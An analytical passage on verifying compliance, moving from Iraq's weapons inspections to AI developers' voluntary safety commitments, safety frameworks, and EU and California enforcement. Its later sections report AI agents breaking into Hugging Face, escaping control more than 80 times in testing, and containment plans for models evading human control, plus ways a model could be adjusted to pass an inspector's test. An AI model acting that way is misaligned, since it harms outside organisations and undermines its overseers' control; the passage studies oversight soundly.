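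| Access to people | Names everyone involved and lets them speak alone | Names few people or has officials listen in | First named about 400 people, when the UN knew of over 3,500; 10 of 38 people had accepted private interviews, seven of them in the previous week |
| Offered help | Accepts it and uses it | Refuses it, or accepts it and changes nothing | Had accepted an offer of experts from South Africa |
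| Easy and hard items | Does whatever it can, even at a high cost | Does the cheap items and leaves the costly ones | Destroyed missiles, but left most questions about the past open |

South Africa was Blix's model of unprompted disclosure. It had dismantled its nuclear weapons and then invited the IAEA to verify this. In the 2000 interview, he recalled that South African officials had handed over documents, suggested sites to visit and offered to show the inspectors anything else they wanted. But South Africa had chosen to disarm, while Iraq had been ordered to. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran, so even a disarmed Iraq may have been reluctant to reveal its weakness.

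Iraqi scientists' refusals to be interviewed in private are weaker evidence of hidden weapons than they seem, because people who feared the regime would have refused whether or not it had weapons. The scientists often insisted on having an official or a tape recorder in the room. Blix thought they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike, and the Acronym Institute quotes Duelfer on the "chronic, systemic fear" among the country's best scientists. Interviews abroad might have helped, but the war began before UNMOVIC could arrange any.

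To judge whether a party is avoiding the hard items, the verifier must first distinguish items that require a sacrifice from items that are impossible. Destroying the missiles was a sacrifice, but it was possible, and Iraq did it in the weeks before the invasion. Proving what it had poured into the ground in 1991 may have been impossible. Keeping the missiles and offering more documents instead would have been a much stronger sign of stalling than failing to provide that proof. Destroying them did not prove that Iraq was honest, because a government might give up missiles to protect something it valued more.

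Timing also helps distinguish stalling from inability. Iraq took most of its useful steps after mid-January, and UNMOVIC found it hard to understand why it had not taken many of them earlier. Iraq could have supplied names in December, so it had been stalling on that point. By March it was doing more of what it could, and a verifier who had already settled on one explanation would have missed the change.

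A small factual error can also make an innocent explanation look false. In January inspectors found 12 empty chemical warheads in a bunker, and Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. Blix told the Council that the bunker was relatively new, so Iraq must have moved the warheads there in the past few years. Two weeks later he said the bunker was not new after all. Iraq's explanation may still have been false, but the main reason to doubt it was gone.

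A verifier should therefore check whether the specific obstacle a party cites is real. For example, when Syria blamed its missed shipping dates on a lack of equipment, the UN's report that Syria had enough equipment was more informative than the missed dates.

### Penalties or help

Scholars of international agreements disagree about which explanation is usually right. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) describes two schools. The management school, led by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, holds that states generally mean to keep their agreements and fail mainly because they lack money or skilled officials, because the rules are unclear, or because other matters come first. Chayes and Chayes argued in 1995 that in such cases coercion is "as misguided as it is costly", and recommended technical help, clearer rules and openness. They added that treaties rarely allow sanctions, and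 that states rarely use the sanctions they have.

The enforcement school holds that states break agreements when they gain by doing so. A state may want the credit for signing without the burden of complying, so monitoring and penalties must remove that gain. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the management school in 1996 that good compliance without penalties proves little, because most treaties require states to do roughly what they would have done anyway. They argued that the more a treaty requires, the larger the penalty must be to support it.

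In the calculation above, a verifier who agrees with Chayes and Chayes might start with a 20% probability that a late party is stalling, and one who agrees with Downs and his colleagues might start with 80%. After one missed milestone, the first verifier would raise the probability to 33% and the second to 89%. Better evidence about the particular party can bring their estimates closer together, though more argument about states in general probably can't.

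Tallberg argues that help and penalties work best together, and bases this mainly on the European Union. The EU first tries to prevent violations with funds, guidance and extra time for new members. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, suspects a violation, it talks informally with the government, which clears up misunderstandings. The Commission then sends a formal notice, then a legal opinion, and finally takes the case to court. A government that ignores the court can face daily fines.

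Most cases end long before that. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices, and only 11% of these cases reached the court. Of the 1,900 cases it closed in 1999, 94% ended before going to court, including 40% that ended before a formal notice. From 1997 to 2000 it proposed fines in 21 cases, but only Greece had to pay, in a case over waste-dumping in Crete.

These figures fit Tallberg's argument but do not prove that the violations ended. He notes that the Commission can measure whether a government has passed the required laws, but that checking how the rules work in practice is exceedingly difficult. Some cases may therefore have been closed after only token compliance. The EU also has an independent court and a Commission that its members cannot easily ignore, and few other verifiers have such institutions.

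Offering help first still has a clear advantage, because it helps separate stalling parties from honest ones. Suppose 100 parties are late, 50 of them stalling and 50 in honest difficulty, and that help gets 80% of the honest parties to finish but only 20% of the stalling ones. That leaves 50 late parties, 40 of them stalling. Waiting until then to penalise anyone would reduce the number of honest parties punished from 50 to 10. Waiting also gives the stalling parties more time, so the offer of help should have a short deadline and the verifier should not cancel charges for lateness.

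The case of Iraq partly supports each school. The offer in Resolution 1284 achieved nothing for nearly three years, and Blix thought that strong outside pressure might explain why Iraq gave his inspectors better access than it had given their predecessors. But threats could not restore records that no longer existed, and Iraq needed a clear list of tasks, which came too late to help.

According to the Iraq Inquiry, Straw told the American secretary of state in December 2002 that the two countries should have a "plan B" that postponed military action, on the grounds that inspections and the threat of force were together containing Saddam. Postponement would have given Iraq time to work on the twelve tasks, and the inspectors time to see whether its new cooperation lasted. It would also have required keeping up a credible threat for months and then inspecting often enough to notice if Iraq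 began making mustard gas again.

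## How AI developers have kept their voluntary safety commitments

Most of the safety commitments that AI developers have made since 2023 had no deadline, so a verifier cannot ask why a developer missed one. Nearly all of them also left the developer to judge its own work.

### The promises as tasks

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

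- test their models by trying to make them behave dangerously, which is called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and with one another
- protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
- publish what their models can and cannot do
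- research the risks that AI poses to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

None of these commitments had a date. The companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it might never have applied to a company that never took the lead. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

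In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025. Anyone can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but the signers named no one to judge whether the frameworks were any good.

Each framework then commits the company to further tasks. Typically, the company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and compares the results with a threshold it chose in advance. If the model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards, and under some frameworks it must stop work until it has them.

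| Commitment | Date | Completion test | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | None | None | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | February 2025 | A published framework | None |
| A company's own framework | Usually an event, such as a model's release | Thresholds the company chose | Usually the company |

### Who published a framework

A month after the Paris summit, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. xAI's was only a draft, which described thresholds and procedures that "could be used". IBM and Samsung had published similar documents that METR did not include in its comparison, so at most six of the 20 signers had published no such document.

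The list was the same when METR updated it in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Z.ai, a Chinese developer that had signed at Seoul, still had no published framework by June 2026. The institute also urged Mistral, a French signer, to publish a full framework.

A company that signed but published nothing has missed the deadline. Token compliance is possible only among the companies that did publish, and whether it occurred depends on what they wrote.

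| Element of the framework | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| How the company may update the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards for released models | 11 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the framework | 10 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |
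| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies explained how they could change their framework, but only seven gave conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

The commitments also varied in how much they required. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Amazon wrote that its developers would apply "appropriate safeguards", which leaves Amazon to decide what is appropriate. Microsoft chose thresholds without numbers and argued that it needed flexibility while understanding of these risks is still poor. This is a fair point because there is no agreed measure of safety, but a company could still specify which tests it will run, when it will run them and who will see the results.

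Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, also examined what the documents commit each company to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, they assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. In an earlier SaferAI rating of companies' risk management, Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, and no company was rated better than "weak".

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

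Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check on the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken word for word from the text, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for answers in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. A promise lacks a usable completion test if two people who have studied it closely disagree a quarter of the time about whether there is evidence that a company kept it.

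The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each earned the mark on two of the three questions. These scores measure only published evidence, so a company that scored zero may still guard its weights well. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and describing a security system in detail can help a thief. The researchers accept these limitations, but note that for each of the three questions, at least one company had published enough to earn the mark.

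High scores can mislead too. Marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either and so had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 received credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Companies also received credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children through its partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

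In 2024, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers directly what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers showed more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or rewarding outside reports, which broadly matches the scores.

Neither method shows whether the promises changed anything. The July 2023 signers averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those who signed that September. The later group had slightly less time, but both had more than 15 months. The researchers suspect that the early signers were already working in ways that fitted the commitments. If so, a high score may reflect what a company would have done anyway. To find out, they suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment. The leading American developers made another set of promises to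 the White House in September 2026, this time with dates.

### Two gradings in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index grades nine AI developers on more than their promises. It uses 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

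In August, Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, graded five developers more narrowly on how well they control their own models. According to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*, Guidelight read dozens of reports on the companies' safety and looked for six practices, including containing models, monitoring them and allowing outside review.

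| Company | Index: overall | Index: safety framework | Guidelight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D+ (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Not graded |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Not graded |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not graded |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

The index's middling grades for frameworks reflect gaps in who makes decisions and on what basis. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without top executives' agreement. xAI has thresholds but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so the institute calls them effectively non-binding. This is close to token compliance, because xAI has a framework but can ignore its results without violating it.

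The grades are less precise than they look. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all lacked a published framework, but the first two received a D- for it and DeepSeek an F. A company that kept all its promises could also lose marks in the index for not answering the institute's questionnaire, or for not endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

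Mistral objected on other grounds, telling AFP that the institute's approach does not suit the way it develops models, which it lets anyone download and modify (*Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, The Straits Times). Some safeguards depend on running the model on the company's own computers, but a framework could still set out tests to run before release. Those tests are more important when a developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

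Guidelight also looked for a containment plan, a protocol prepared in advance for when a company finds a model trying to escape human control. The plan should specify whose access the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and when to shut it down. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) reports that OpenAI had the highest score, 3 out of 5, while Anthropic and Meta came last. OpenAI had no formal plan that outsiders could identify, but it earned its score because it had repeatedly stopped work, including internal training, after safety incidents and had described what had to happen before work resumed.

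Adler linked OpenAI's better score to the break-in at Hugging Face, after which OpenAI revealed more about how it isolates misbehaving models. Because the scores rely on public evidence, a company with an equally good plan may score lower if it has never had to respond publicly to a model's escape.

OpenAI replied that it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work or taking it offline, and that it has used this process. A Google spokesperson said the report did not capture all of the company's safety measures. According to Inc. Russia, the spokesperson did not answer whether Google has an undisclosed containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it has one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risk. Google and Meta could have given these answers whether or not they had such plans.

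In Inc. Russia, Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, gave an innocent reason for companies' silence. A company that breaks a very specific public promise may be sued for misleading advertising, while one that promises only to "take appropriate measures" runs much less risk. Companies can therefore have a legal reason to make vague promises, at least until other laws require them to publish specific ones.

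### Commitments rewritten before they bind

A company that sets its own safety commitments can also change them. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of dangerous ability to a level of safeguards. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* explains that Anthropic's most powerful model that September needed third-level safeguards, and that a model better at AI research would need fourth-level ones. The policy was one of the seven policies with conditions for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

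The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

An early version of OpenAI's framework, quoted by METR, allowed the company to develop a model further only if the model's risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, which ruled out only the top grade, "critical". On 7 August 2026, after the index had reported the weakened promises, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might be the first to have critical abilities in cyberattacks. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet new, stricter security standards,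 slowed its research and delayed the release, but still planned to go ahead.

OpenAI's framework had some effect, since delaying a leading model is expensive. The old rule might not have stopped Astra either, because safeguards might have brought its risk down to "high". But OpenAI wrote the new security standards itself, after it knew what the model could do, and it also decided which uses met them. Outsiders could see that the company had acted, but they had no fixed rule for judging whether it had done enough.

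Google DeepMind's revisions strengthened its safety framework in some ways and weakened it in others. The Future of Life Institute praises the company for extending the framework to manipulation, to models with goals their developers did not intend and to models used inside the company. The same report asks the company to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing. A verifier who counted the topics in each version would have recorded only the improvement. According to La Nación, Guidelight gave Google some credit for having its latest safety plans but marked it down for not yet putting them into practice.

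Competition is the main reason for these changes. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that some newer policies make a company's action depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But the Future of Life Institute reports that each of these proposals requires several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

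There is a serious argument for not keeping a promise to pause. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous models a few months later, from companies that take less care. But developers had rivals in 2023 too, so when they made the promise they could have foreseen that competition would give them a reason to break it. A promise to pause is mainly useful when a developer would lose a lot by pausing, and it would lose the most when rivals are close behind.

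Conditional promises are also much harder to break. Suppose two companies each promise to pause if the other does. They keep their word if both pause or if neither does, so an outsider who sees both continuing development has not found a violation. Such a promise could still work if it specified what would start a pause and who would decide, but the institute found that the proposals define neither of these, nor what would end a pause.

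Whether a revision is an update, a withdrawal or token compliance depends mostly on four things.

| | Legitimate update | Withdrawal | Token compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Something the company has learned since | The cost of keeping the promise | None, or one that does not fit the change |
| Effect | Serves the original purpose at least as well | Removes the obligation | Keeps the appearance of an obligation |
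| Timing | Before the old rule would have mattered | At any time | Repeatedly, whenever a rule is about to apply |
| What the company claims afterwards | The new promise replaces the old one | It no longer makes the promise | It still makes the promise |

By these tests, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. It made the change openly, so critics could identify exactly what it had removed, and it did not claim to have completed a task it had dropped. Its other commitments remained, and the institute still gave its framework the highest grade of the nine. The change would become token compliance if Anthropic kept using the old promise to reassure customers or governments, or if it loosened its rules each time a model came close to breaking them.

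The timing of the revision is inconclusive. In early April 2026, about two months later, Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a few trusted organisations because of its ability to find security flaws. The company was therefore still willing to hold a model back, to its own disadvantage, without the old promise requiring it. But models with alarming abilities were also close when Anthropic changed the rule. Neither fact shows that the old policy would have required a pause.

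Companies could make revisions to their frameworks easier to trust by limiting when they take effect. For example, a change that loosens a rule could apply only after six months, and never to a model already in training. A company that had found a rule mistaken would lose little by waiting, while one that wanted to avoid a rule that was about to block its next model would have to break it publicly. All twelve frameworks already had a section on updates, so adding this limit would take only a few more sentences.

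### What outsiders can infer from published documents

Outsiders can check on their own whether a company kept a promise to publish. They can establish that Z.ai had no framework in June 2026, that xAI had only a draft in March 2025, and that Anthropic removed a commitment. They can also compare a framework with what the company later announces about itself, as with Astra.

Outsiders have difficulty checking a promise about what a company does internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. Even accurate test results for the public product would not reveal this. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't check individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

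A company's silence is harder to interpret than a false statement, and how suspicious it is depends on how likely the company would be to publish the information if it had done the work. Suppose half of all companies reward outsiders who report flaws, and 90% of those advertise it, since a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports. If a company has published nothing about rewards, the probability that it offers them falls from 50% to 9%. Suppose also that half of all companies protect their model weights well, but only 30% of those describe how. Silence then lowers the probability of good protection only from 50% to 41%.

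These percentages are invented, but the difference affects how to interpret the White House scores. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on rewarding outside reports, which Wang and colleagues found especially surprising because companies have every reason to publicise such schemes. Those zeros are probably better evidence of a broken promise than the eleven zeros for weight security, even though the average score for weight security was lower. Someone would have to inspect the eleven companies from the inside to learn what they do to protect their weights.

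## Legal powers to check AI developers in the European Union and the United States

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from AI developers, test their models with as much access as the developers' own staff have, and fine companies that mislead it. California, where most of the leading developers are based, relies mainly on documents and reports that the companies write themselves.

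### California's SB 53 as a list of tasks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, the law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 calculations. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping the company's control.

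Most of the tasks are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and the next section covers incidents. The table separates what an outsider can confirm by seeing that a document exists from what depends on the document's content.

| Task for a large developer | Deadline | Check of existence | Check of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Standing duty | It is on the company's website and covers the required topics | The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards |
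| Follow the framework | Standing duty | None | Whether the company did what it wrote |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with a justification | 30 days | The new version and a reason are public | The company decides what reason to give |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | On release | The report is public | It must not be materially misleading about catastrophic risk |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | The summary arrived | It must not be materially misleading |
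| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The report arrived on time | Whether the company left anything out |

The duty to follow the framework is the main advance on the voluntary commitments, because it makes it illegal for a company to break its own published promises. But the company still writes those promises, and the threat of a fine gives its lawyers another reason to keep them vague.

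The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. It applies to missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework. For a company large enough to face it, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. By the penalty condition, one such fine would not deter a developer that saves more than that by skipping a promised test, so deterrence depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

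Two of the deadlines also depend on how closely the company checks its own models. The 15 days begin when the company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important. Similarly, the three-monthly summary covers "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company that assesses little has little to summarise. The state can guard against both problems by checking whether the framework promises monitoring and assessments, and then whether the company carried them out.

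The 30-day rule makes it easier to judge revisions. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that OpenAI rewrote its safety framework after the Hugging Face break-in. If such a change is material, SB 53 requires the company to publish a justification, which outsiders can compare with what it changed. The rule doesn't stop a company from loosening a promise shortly before it would have mattered.

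### Trusting and verifying

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The law is partly meant to produce evidence for later decisions, because legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed.

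The report treats several questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The answers will determine how much of the table's content column the state can use. If California accepts a framework of general principles, checking whether a developer follows it will be a weak test. Singer and colleagues also say that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

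Under SB 53, California trusts companies from the first day but has yet to build the capacity to check them. It needs that capacity all the more because the law gives officials no power to test a model themselves. One contributor to the report has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI.

SB 53 has inspired similar legislation in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Compared with SB 53, it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and to publish more detailed frameworks. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar, so the added detail may be the RAISE Act's most useful feature for a verifier.

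### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models, generally those trained with at least 10^25 calculations (a tenth of California's threshold), must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

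The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice turns them into more specific tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. It can also expect more requests for information, because officials will know less about its methods.

The Code sets deadlines for first reporting an incident by type of harm: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report explaining the root cause and corrective measures within 60 days of its resolution. A company that sends a brief notice on time has therefore met only the first of these requirements.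 SB 53 does not set out a similar sequence of reports.

For most new models, signatories must also bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate access, information and time. The Code recommends at least 20 working days before release. Words such as "adequate" are open to interpretation, but under the Act the Commission, not the company, decides whether the measures were good enough.

### Requests for information, evaluations and fines

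The Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and it normally starts by requesting information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for the answers.

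The word "incomplete" matters most for token compliance, because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer without having to prove that any of it was false.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself to assess compliance when the answers to its questions are insufficient. It can also do so to investigate a risk of large-scale harm, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

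Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July, fills in the procedure, and several of its rules address familiar ways of defeating an inspection:

- The Commission may demand every level of access that the provider's employees have, including to the weights and the computers that run the model.
- It may make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do. A company that could read their questions might later adjust its model to pass the same test.
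- A company that wants more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are substantiated and whether the delay would harm the investigation.
- The Commission can reopen a closed case if it relied on misleading information or if the company fails to keep a binding commitment.

The Commission also picks the experts, after considering any contracts they have had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. The company may object that an expert is unqualified or not independent, but it has no right to choose another. This removes much of the conflict of interest that arises when a company hires its own auditor.

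Waiting for the case to expire is also a poor strategy for a developer. The Commission has five years from the day the conduct stops to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. If the danger is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence, before it opens proceedings.

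The order of events weakens the AI Office's power to check compliance. The office must find a company's written answers insufficient before it can evaluate compliance, so the company could gain time by supplying them in instalments. An access request also gives the company notice of the evaluation. The office doesn't have to wait for written answers if it has grounds to investigate a large-scale risk.

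Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. These include ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer and refusing access to a model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which can exceed what it saved by not fully complying. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

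### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to AI developers. The exact day comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. A legal briefing carried by Mondaq (2026) gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on Wednesday 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places on the weekend of 29–30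 August.

The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. Questions about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal inquiries. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none. A sketchy summary is a typical token performance, because the document exists but copyright holders learn little from it.

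Each request had to set a reply period, since the Act fixes no standard one. Public accounts do not give the period the AI Office chose. Some companies had answered within seven weeks, since the news site Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies. The office called these "simple" requests. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for ignoring that one. A company may therefore gain some time by not replying, but it immediately risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer.

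The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests for information. In October, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission was seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks their models had carried out during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. The October reports mention no finding that either company broke the law.

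Euronews also asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The doubt is reasonable, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased OpenAI model. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the narrower reading prevailed, the AI Office could lose oversight of a model during the months when only its developer knows what it can do. As written, SB 53 is stronger on this point, because it requires summaries of the risks from internal use.

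The AI Office's capacity will limit how many answers it can test. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the office has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, and a panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint evaluators from this panel, but its members are outside advisers, not testing staff. With more than 30 companies to question, the office will have to accept many answers without testing them and choose a few models to examine closely.

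### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has had to use its general powers to investigate businesses to seek information about the Hugging Face attack. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into security incidents involving the company's models. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

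On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the complaint, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI had by then supplied a little already public material, blog posts that the state calls "self-serving", and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders that described only some of the incidents, and only in general terms. The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

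The suit makes two claims, both under laws that apply to any business. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices. The state says that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

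OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court orders and the surrender of profits could matter far more.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. No court has tested the state's allegations.

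If the complaint describes OpenAI's answers accurately, they look like token compliance. Investigators gain nothing from documents they could already read online, and a redacted summary leaves the company to decide what they learn. But by the state's own account, OpenAI also gave a figure of more than 80 incidents, higher than anything it had disclosed publicly, which a company determined to reveal nothing would be unlikely to have supplied. There can also be honest reasons for a slow or redacted answer. OpenAI had less than seven weeks after the subpoena, and details of an attack may expose a victim's weaknesses or help another attacker.

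The state could distinguish between these explanations by choosing ten of the incidents at random and requesting the complete, unredacted records under a court's protection. Neither secrecy nor the volume of work would then be a good excuse. If the company still sent summaries, that would be much stronger evidence of stalling than its slowness in October.

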